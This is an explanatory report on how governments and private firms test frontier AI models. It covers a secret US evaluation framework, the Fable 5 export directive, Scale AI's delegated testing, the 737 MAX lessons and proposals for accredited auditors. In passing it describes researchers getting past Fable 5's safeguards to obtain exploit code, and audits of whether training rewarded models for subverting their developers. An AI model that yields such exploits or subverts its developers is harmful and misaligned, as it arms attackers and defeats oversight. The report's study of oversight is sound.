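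Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the organisation's case that the executive branch was deciding which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. Such control would go beyond the order, which disclaims any power to approve releases, but outsiders cannot check whether officials are keeping to that limit without seeing the framework.

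In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reported that the first documents ran to 132 pages and that officials had blacked out almost everything of substance. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption, as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of a further 30 records (60 pages). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that officials had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government still had to supply an index of the withheld records, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes it. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, nearly all emails, told AI companies which trusted partners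 could have a covered model before its release. Officials withheld the partners' names partly because they came from confidential customer lists.

The emails run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework. They also suggest that developers' existing customers have an advantage in getting early access, although the index doesn't show how officials choose among them.

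Secrecy about the benchmark's questions and exact threshold is easier to defend than secrecy about the scheme's legal authority, because a developer who knew either the questions or the threshold could train a model to score just below it. Publishing the legal authority would not create that risk. The government pointed to a draft executive order from May as the authority, but withheld the draft under an exemption for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. It did not claim the national-security exemption. The framework may contain sensitive details, but officials could describe a developer's rights and duties without revealing any test questions.

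### The export directive on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cyber work. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

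According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also names the Amazon report as the trigger.

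So a private company had run the test that led to the directive. There is no public evidence of a result from the classified benchmark, which was not due until August. Secret government tests could also have influenced the decision. Before launch, the government's testers, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

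The Amazon finding was also weak evidence that Fable 5 had made attackers more dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to other models, a comparison that should have come before any decision. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop also judged that the abilities in the Amazon report were not new. The Amazon researchers had found a gap in the safeguards, but it apparently did not give attackers any new ability.

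The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" suggests licensing, which an executive order disclaims.

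The administration's approach was criticized as ad hoc and transactional by Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush. Anthropic also objected to the process, though it accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases under transparent rules set out in law. The episode supports that position better than it supports secret testing. A published standard for judging jailbreaks would have required officials to ask whether weaker models could do the same thing, and they could have found out with a few days of testing.

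### How much of this work only the state can do

The case for state testing of AI models is strongest for nuclear weapons risks. Weapon designs are secret, few people outside government-controlled institutions have worked on them, and a mistaken judgement could be disastrous. Anthropic had many AI specialists but still needed the NNSA to identify which answers were dangerous.

Even in classified testing, "the state" includes contractors, who run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest, under government sponsorship. Their expertise, secure facilities and cleared staff qualify the laboratories to handle weapons questions. A private company could in principle acquire all three, but the government would still decide who got a clearance and what they could see. Because there are few frontier developers and few weapons scientists, a market for testing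 models' nuclear knowledge would bring little benefit.

Cyber testing is different because thousands of people outside government find vulnerabilities for a living, and Amazon's researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards. AISI publishes many of its cyber results, so this kind of testing doesn't have to be classified even when a government does it. The NSA can still contribute knowledge of how foreign intelligence services attack, and perhaps of vulnerabilities that nobody has made public. That is a good reason for the NSA to run some secret tests, but not for making its classified benchmark the main one.

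Private companies' expertise in this area now extends to cryptography, historically one of the NSA's specialities. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

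Because Anthropic published the attacks, outsiders could examine them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains why the HAWK attack was easier to check than the AES one. Anyone can run the HAWK code for a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the secret key. The AES result is a subtler improvement in speed, which nobody can confirm by simply breaking something. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to check that the theorem means what the researchers intended.

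On 2 December, the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, but it did not describe them. The following day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), he would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on advances in cryptography that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they also withheld the methods.

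Private developers made one of the most serious cyber discoveries to come from AI so far while testing their own models. They had the skill to find it, but the difficulty was in judging afterwards how urgent the threat was, warning the right people and keeping the method from attackers. Governments have channels for this that companies lack, and the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through one of them.

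Whitehouse's confirmation is stronger evidence than a warning from the NSA alone, but it is hard to say how much stronger, because the information came from the United States and outside cryptographers cannot tell how thoroughly the British agency checked it. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a separate case that same week, involving Anthropic research on a theoretical attack against the next generation of encryption standards. The NCSC judged that the research posed no threat and advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables. Outside cryptographers were better able to challenge this judgement because they could read Anthropic's paper.

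Withholding the December methods was probably right, at least until organisations have replaced the affected algorithms. That justifies keeping a particular method secret for a limited time, but it gives much less support to keeping the rules of a testing scheme secret indefinitely.

### Checking a secret test

Nobody outside the cleared group can repeat a classified test, so a mistake in it may last for years. After its July incident, AISI disclosed its faulty prompt so other evaluators could check their own prompts. If an NSA benchmark had a similar fault, other testers would probably never hear of it, and a developer whose model got the wrong label would struggle to show why.

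The order increases this risk by giving the NSA director a large part in both setting the threshold and deciding which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch errors. The NSA also has its own reasons to want early access to powerful hacking tools, because it spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Three days after the order, the president issued a memorandum directing national-security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency in that position may judge a model fairly, but it has a stake in the result. The Congressional Research Service warned that bringing sensitive model details and cyber-threat data together in federal systems also gives foreign spies an attractive target.

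The Federation's remedy relies on federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term work for the government under agreements restricting what they can do for anyone else. The Defense Department would appoint some of them as outside assessors. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The assessors would examine the evidence, but cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federal government already approves cloud-computing services in a similar way.

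Under the proposal, NIST would also consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, so that a water company or a bank could see whether it qualified for early access. This part would be easy to adopt on its own. It wouldn't reveal anything about the benchmark, and it would make it harder for officials to favour politically connected companies.

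Research centres have an advantage over commercial evaluators in this role because they don't depend on developers' fees and already have secure buildings, cleared staff and cybersecurity experience. The Federation concedes that another assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable, because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. Time may be the harder constraint. If the government has only 30 days with a model, an assessor can't wait for the NSA to finish before starting. It would have to work alongside the agency or check the benchmark before the model arrived.

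A more serious weakness is that the centres depend on the government much as commercial evaluators depend on developers. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already provides much of their funding. The Federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as a strength. Those relationships would make the work easier, but they could also make a centre reluctant to embarrass an important customer. Congress could reduce the problem by guaranteeing the assessors' funding for several years and having them send their disagreements directly to the intelligence committees.

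Even then, the public would have to trust two secret judgements instead of one. There may be no better option for nuclear tests. For cyber tests, the NSA could publish a set of retired or less sensitive tasks, let outside evaluators run them on the same models, and compare the results with its classified scores. A large discrepancy would show that something needed investigating without revealing the questions that must stay secret.

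## Delegated testing: the Scale AI agreement

Governments can also hand testing to a private company, at least where the tests involve few secrets. The United States tried this in February 2025. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) had authorised Scale AI as the first outside evaluator to assess models on its behalf. Scale's main business was supplying AI training data.

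Under delegation, a private body tests models on the state's behalf, using criteria that the state has helped to write. Scale had already worked for the government as an ordinary contractor, developing tests for tools the Defense Department might use itself. In 2024 the department gave it a one-year contract to work out how to test language models for military use. According to Scale's description, carried by Business Wire, the work included benchmarks for tasks such as organising the findings of after-action reports.

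An auditor hired by a developer works for the company it examines. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while people questioned how independent those evaluators were. A delegated tester, by contrast, should answer to the state even when a developer has asked for the test. By that standard, the Scale agreement was only partly delegation, because the state might never see the result.

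### What the agreement offered

Most public information about the terms comes from Scale AI. The company announced that its research arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab, would develop the tests jointly with the institute, and that Scale would then run them. A developer of any size could volunteer a model, have it tested once, and choose whether to share the results with the American institute and its counterparts abroad.

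"Authorised" therefore carried little legal weight. Scale could not require a developer to provide a model, and its announcement set out no consequences for a bad score. The agreement was a Collaborative Research and Development Agreement, which lets a government body and a company do research together. This is very different from accrediting many competing firms. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, later said the idea grew out of the company's early dealings with the institute.

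The tests were to cover subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Scale compared them to college readiness tests and told developers that the results could help them improve a model before release. That gave developers a reason to volunteer, but a government can learn little about a model's chemical weapons risk from its mathematics score.

The rule on sharing results was a bigger weakness because developers could keep bad results to themselves, so the institute would tend to see the better ones. A stricter rule might have deterred volunteers, and some developers could have made good use of a private warning. But a government that wants to know about dangerous models needs the bad results most.

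Scale argued mainly that, without outside testers, governments would have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive and would probably still not meet demand. This argument was somewhat persuasive in February 2025, when the institute's testing agreements were with large developers and smaller ones had no obvious way to get one. Letting a developer take one test and send the results to several governments could also avoid a lot of duplicated work.

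The case for delegation is weaker for frontier models, because few companies make them. A state institute can plausibly test the major releases of a handful of developers, as AISI has tried to do. A government that delegates testing also still has to pay people who can write criteria and judge whether a contractor's test was any good.

### The first published benchmark

Scale published nothing from the partnership for 20 months, until it released DualChem on 28 October 2026. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate research or to cause harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the agreement as ongoing. Fenkell would not discuss other work under it, but he said the company was having great discussions with CAISI and the administration.

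Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Officials and other government experts also helped decide the scope and question categories. Chemists then developed the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. The government had more influence over the subject than the 2025 announcement implied, though Scale seems to have done most of the detailed work.

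Scale ran the questions on more than 30 models. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that they averaged about 50% accuracy and that the best reached about 67%. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and about 48% with one. That is a large gain, but chemistry graduates are not novices, and Sehwag had told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much a model could help a novice. Answering questions is also much easier than making a dangerous substance in a laboratory.

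Models often recognised that a question might have a harmful use and answered it anyway. The team found no tendency for them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although Sehwag had expected one. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also matched the experts' ratings only weakly. This mismatch is more worrying than the willingness to answer, because a model that can't tell serious cases from trivial ones will make mistakes however often it refuses. Answering may often be right, since a student who asks how to purify a compound, for example, usually has an innocent reason.

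The agreement produced DualChem, but this is a different product from the one Scale advertised in 2025. Neither Scale nor FedScoop named a developer that had volunteered an unreleased model or sent its results to an institute. Putting 600 questions to a model takes only black-box access, so Scale could have run the benchmark without special help from developers. The partnership has shown that a company and a government can write a test together, but it has not yet shown publicly that developers will use an authorised evaluator before a launch.

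### Scale's customers and its largest investor

Scale had a conflict of interest from the start. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) described it as best known for labelling data for all the major AI companies, including Google and OpenAI. Scale might have to evaluate models that its own data had helped to train. A harsh evaluation could upset a customer and reflect badly on Scale's data.

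The conflict grew in June 2025, when Meta, which develops AI models, invested $14.3 billion in Scale. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta received a 49% stake in non-voting shares and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), said the deal would substantially expand Scale's business with Meta.

Scale quickly tried to reassure its other customers. *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to customers' confidential information. It also said that Wang would stay out of daily management and that the board's rules provided for directors to withdraw from matters in which they had a conflict. Bloomberg Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) reported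 that the interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said Meta would have no preferential access to anything.

These safeguards do much more to address the risk that Meta might learn its rivals' secrets than the risk that Scale might test Meta's models too leniently. Non-voting shares keep Meta from outvoting the other owners, but Scale's managers still know that Meta is their biggest investor and a large customer.

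Some customers were apparently not reassured. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties. OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale, but this is weaker evidence of distrust because OpenAI told CNBC, in a story reposted by Newsio (2025), that it had started doing so six to 12 months earlier and that the Meta deal had not influenced the decision. Both companies may have kept some work with Scale, since *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still listed them among the laboratories that Scale's frontier data team serves.

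Scale's own view of its data helps to explain why a rival might worry. Fenkell (2026) argued against sales to Chinese laboratories in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, writing that the data used to train and test frontier models reveals where American capabilities are heading. If so, it could also show Meta where Google's are heading. An unreleased model, which an authorised evaluator would need to access, would reveal even more.

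Estrada (2026), in *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*, reported that by December 2026 Wang was both chair of Scale and Meta's chief AI officer. Scale's customers included Meta and the US Department of War. The company is becoming less dependent on developers, and Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, expected its AI applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months. But deSouza wants to deepen Scale's work with the leading AI laboratories, so the conflict will probably last.

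There is no public evidence that Scale has softened a result, and the DualChem findings are unflattering to developers. But Scale may also be tempted to include the benchmark's questions in the training data it sells, which would make the benchmark less valuable. CAISI could reduce both risks fairly cheaply by having another evaluator test Meta's models and by withholding some questions from Scale.

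### Seoul, and the plan of May 2026

Scale signed a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025. Scale AI (2025) described plans to work together on research, red teaming, new benchmarks, models of possible threats and international standards. None of this authorised Scale to assess AI models on the institute's behalf, so the research partnership was weaker than the American arrangement was meant to be.

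The partners also agreed to help inform how South Korea puts its AI Basic Act into practice, which deserves more scrutiny than it has had. Scale AI, which earns money from AI developers, would be advising on a law that governs those developers. Governments often take advice from industry, but an evaluator that helps write the rules and then sells compliance tests has an interest in rules that require a lot of testing.

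Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (May 2026) set out a more ambitious plan for the United States. Agencies would choose the risks to examine and supply experts, such as specialists in pathogens for a biological test. Outside evaluators would build and run the tests and deliver their findings to the government, which would interpret them and warn the people who needed to prepare. Developers would provide early access under formal agreements.

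The plan corrects the two main faults of the 2025 offer by covering national-security risks and giving the government the findings whether or not the developer likes them. It would also let evaluators test a new Chinese model within days of its release, even though the developer is unlikely to cooperate. Scale argued that developers currently control what gets tested, how it is tested, and what becomes public, which is largely true under voluntary agreements.

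Scale's argument is weaker where it says the plan needs no new legislation. Scale complained that developers' cooperation was ad hoc and said a systematic approach should be required. But nobody can require it without a law, and a developer could still refuse access to a model it expected to do badly.

Having an outside evaluator run the tests while officials interpret them also creates a problem. Officials would need the evaluator's transcripts and some experience of running such tests themselves to tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or weak elicitation. The government would therefore need technical staff even under Scale's plan, though perhaps fewer than AISI has.

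### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has long delegated certification work to some of the manufacturers' own employees, called authorised representatives. Boeing's representatives did such work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

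Investigators focused on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. The Transportation Department inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA had badly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash, partly because FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing types of aircraft.

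The Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee was harsher. It blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). The committee also found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, which reduced scrutiny of the system.

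The committee documented several cases in which authorised representatives did not pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. According to Business Jet Traveler, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not take them to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. Boeing also withheld data on how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The rules did not require it to share the data, and the committee thought they should.

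Defenders of delegation can point to a long record. The FAA replied that its certification processes had consistently produced safe designs, as AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reported, and its head told Congress that the system was not broken. Two crashes are not enough to show that government engineers would have done better across thousands of routine decisions. Government-run tests can also be compromised. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots during the 737 MAX's recertification.

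The most useful lesson for AI is that if the state doesn't understand what it has delegated, both sides can follow the agreed procedure and still miss the danger. Delegation worked best on familiar parts of an aircraft and failed on a new system, and much of what matters in frontier models is new. Saving money on technical staff is therefore a risky reason to delegate. The inspector general found the FAA short of engineering resources even after the crashes, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). CAISI is also short of money.

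The duty to report also carries over to authorised evaluators. An evaluator that finds something alarming should have to tell the government directly, even if the developer objects or the finding falls outside the agreed test.

The lesson about employees applies less well to Scale. Boeing paid the representatives who checked its aircraft, and the inspector general found that some had faced undue pressure. Scale's staff do not work for Google or OpenAI, whose managers can switch to another firm but cannot dismiss an evaluator. A closer parallel would be a developer's own employees certifying its models for CAISI. Meta's stake brings Scale somewhat closer to that arrangement, but only for Meta's models.

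The drawback of independence is that an outside firm sees only what a developer shows it, whereas Boeing's representatives had inside knowledge of the aircraft. The FAA could also refuse to certify an aircraft, and it grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. Under the terms Scale announced in 2025, CAISI had no such power over a model, and a developer could withhold a failed test result from CAISI.

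## Proposals for an accredited market of private testers

The Scale agreement gave one company an official role. In an accredited market, many testers would compete for the work, and a public or professional body would decide which were good enough to do it.

Someone first writes criteria for testers, such as how hard they must try to draw out a model's hacking ability. An accreditor then checks testers' staff, methods and independence against these criteria. Developers hire a tester from the approved list, either because the law requires it or because a good report brings benefits such as customers or protection from lawsuits. A tester that does poor work loses its accreditation and, as a result, most of its business.

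The main plans divide responsibility for testing differently. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private regulators. California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general approve private certifiers. In a proposal from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded, Brundage and colleagues offer a scale for describing how thorough an audit was. The UK government's 2025 roadmap starts by building an assurance profession. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves almost everything to the developers.

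| Plan | Who sets the criteria | Who approves testers | Must developers hire one? | What a poor tester could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes, and private regulators write the detailed requirements | Government | Yes, by law | Its licence |
| SB 813, as introduced | Private certifiers, in plans that the attorney general reviews | Attorney general | No, but a certificate helps in court | Its designation |
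| AVERI | AVERI proposes four levels of assurance | Nobody yet | No | Its reputation |
| UK roadmap | A consortium works on a code of ethics and a skills framework | A future professional scheme | No | Possibly its staff's professional standing |
| White House accord | Each developer | Each developer | Companies have pledged to, but no law requires it | Its contract |

### Licensed private regulators

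Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works for Anthropic, propose that governments choose the outcomes regulation should achieve and let private regulators decide how. They argue that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal aims into technical requirements while the technology keeps changing, and that industry standards bodies have the technical skill but were not elected to decide how much risk the public should bear.

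A government might set a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions for banks that use AI. A licensed regulator could build software that samples its clients' transactions automatically, and the government would judge the regulator by how much fraud got through. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of the plan, describes several licensed regulators, some of them non-profits, competing in each field. They would have more power than today's evaluators because they could set requirements for their clients and penalise violations.

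Unlike fraud, the disasters that people fear from frontier models are too rare to measure by counting. If a government would tolerate no more than one disaster per 1,000 model releases, it would have to see about 3,000 releases without a disaster to be 95% confident that a private regulator's clients met the target. A handful of developers will take a very long time to release that many models. The government could measure substitutes instead, such as how often outside attackers get past the clients' safeguards, but choosing good substitutes takes the technical skill that Hadfield and Clark think governments lack. They accept that regulatory markets won't work in every case, and catastrophic risk looks like one of the harder cases.

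The plan has a clearer advantage internationally, because frontier models reach users in many countries. A private regulator licensed in several countries could do much of the work once rather than repeating it in each, and governments could recognise tests that a regulator had done under another country's rules.

Hadfield and Clark first made the idea public in December 2019, and their full article appeared in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026. In 2024, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a market in AI testing companies, although he had long favoured leaving AI regulation to industry.

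### Certificates, assurance levels and a profession

SB 813 proposed a similar system under state law. As McNerney introduced it, a private body would send the attorney general its plan for assessing AI models. The attorney general could designate the body as a certifier and later revoke the designation if, for example, the body lost its independence from the industry or its methods became outdated. Developers could choose whether to seek a certificate. A developer sued over an injury caused by a certified model could use the certificate as a defence. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes this kind of arrangement and calls the certifiers independent verification organisations.

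The defence would give developers a strong reason to volunteer. But a certificate from a careless body would help a developer in court as much as one from a careful body, at least until the attorney general noticed that the body was careless.

Brundage and colleagues focus on what an audit's result means. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced. With this scale, an insurer could distinguish a few weeks of testing from a year of inspection, even if both ended in a favourable report. The levels measure only how much confidence an audit can support, so a thorough audit could still find a company's safety work poor.

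The UK government has put off accrediting assurance firms, because an accreditor needs an agreed standard to judge them against, and much of AI assurance has none. Under its roadmap, the government instead set up a consortium to work on a voluntary code of ethics, the skills assurers need and the information companies should give them. Individual professionals would probably be certified before firms are accredited. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

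This order makes sense, because accreditation against weak standards would give buyers false confidence and could discourage testers from trying better methods. But in the meantime buyers have little basis for choosing a tester, and developers are already hiring them. The roadmap also covers every kind of AI assurance, most of it for ordinary business systems. A qualification broad enough for that market may be weak evidence that its holder can test a frontier model.

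### The White House accord

The United States has moved faster, with far fewer rules. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four "layers" each company promised: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

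The external auditor's job is to establish whether the developer's controls work as intended, not whether they are adequate. If a developer chose a weak control, an honest auditor could still report that it worked as intended.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

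A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took up the work on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had until about mid-February to decide how government should handle the technology. Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or a failure to take responsibility, but their first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

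On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed that by 31 December each company would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its technical controls in place. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on the board committees, which they "will aim" to have meet by the same date, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story.

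The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. An early start could help, since an experienced auditor may notice that a draft standard is impossible to test. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge its own advice. Desai (2026) describes a similar case in *Schellman CEO*, in which a firm helps design a developer's controls and then assesses them.

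Avani Desai mainly objects that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She would add minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of the auditors' work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from such rules, but anyone can check the two-page accord and see that these definitions are missing.

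The timetable also sets no date by which auditors must finish, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive no report in 2027 and still have met its deadline. Companies face no penalty for missing a date, hiring an unqualified firm or ignoring the auditor's findings. The task force could fix much of this without Congress by publishing criteria for auditors and a date for first reports, and by naming the companies that fall short.

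### Who is in the running

Two of the six companies had chosen outside evaluators before the December meeting. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Other candidates come from consulting and conventional auditing. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients. Desai describes a joint product from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The product combines a standard examination of a company's internal controls with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter. She argues that technical evaluators understand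 how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and evidence, but neither can automatically assess everything. A good audit would probably need both kinds of expertise.

Other proposals are stranger. Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. Newcomers are appealing partly because some White House officials and AI executives consider the established evaluators too close to the leading developers.

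Without official criteria, developers are writing their own. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication. Its agreements then gave each assessor a defined subject. According to Mowshowitz, six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

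These are serious investigations by capable organisations. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling its promise under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, which shows how little the accord requires. Goodfire's findings, for example, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and an accreditor would have to decide whether such work counts as an audit.

### Capacity, speed and variety

Supporters of an accredited market of private testers argue that governments cannot do enough testing themselves, that private firms adapt faster, and that many testers will find problems that a single tester would miss.

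There is money for more private capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, about five times AISI's budget. It is less clear that governments need the help. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed American framework that relies on private assessors, objected that with roughly five frontier laboratories to assess, a government could do the work faster and more independently than a market that starts from nothing.

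Apollo's pilot gives a rough idea of how many staff testing would need. It took six people four months, or two person-years, to cover one subject at one company. A team of 36, about the size of AISI's staff in 2024, could do the same work at all six signatories three times a year. But the pilot covers only the risk that models will subvert their developers. Covering ten subjects at the same depth would take 360 people, which is beyond CAISI's means and perhaps beyond AISI's. The case for private capacity is therefore weak if testing means a few dangerous-capability tests before each release, but much stronger if it means continuous inspection of how companies train and use their models.

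Funding also can't quickly produce skilled auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Many people with those skills already work for developers. An accreditor would therefore have to either approve very few firms at first or accept teams with known gaps in expertise.

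On speed, Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better tools for overseeing AI, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build. AISI is a counterexample, since it built Inspect and some of the hardest cyber ranges in use. CAISI's instability is better evidence for their view. An accredited market could also have let approved firms continue the riskiest cyber tests during AISI's two-month pause.

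Yet the developer's schedule often limits a tester more than the tester's own pace does. If a developer gives evaluators five days with a model before launch, a private firm has five days too. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release, but the developer could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time. The rule would therefore hold only for models that CAISI had enough staff to evaluate in time. Private assessors could help by running several tests at once.

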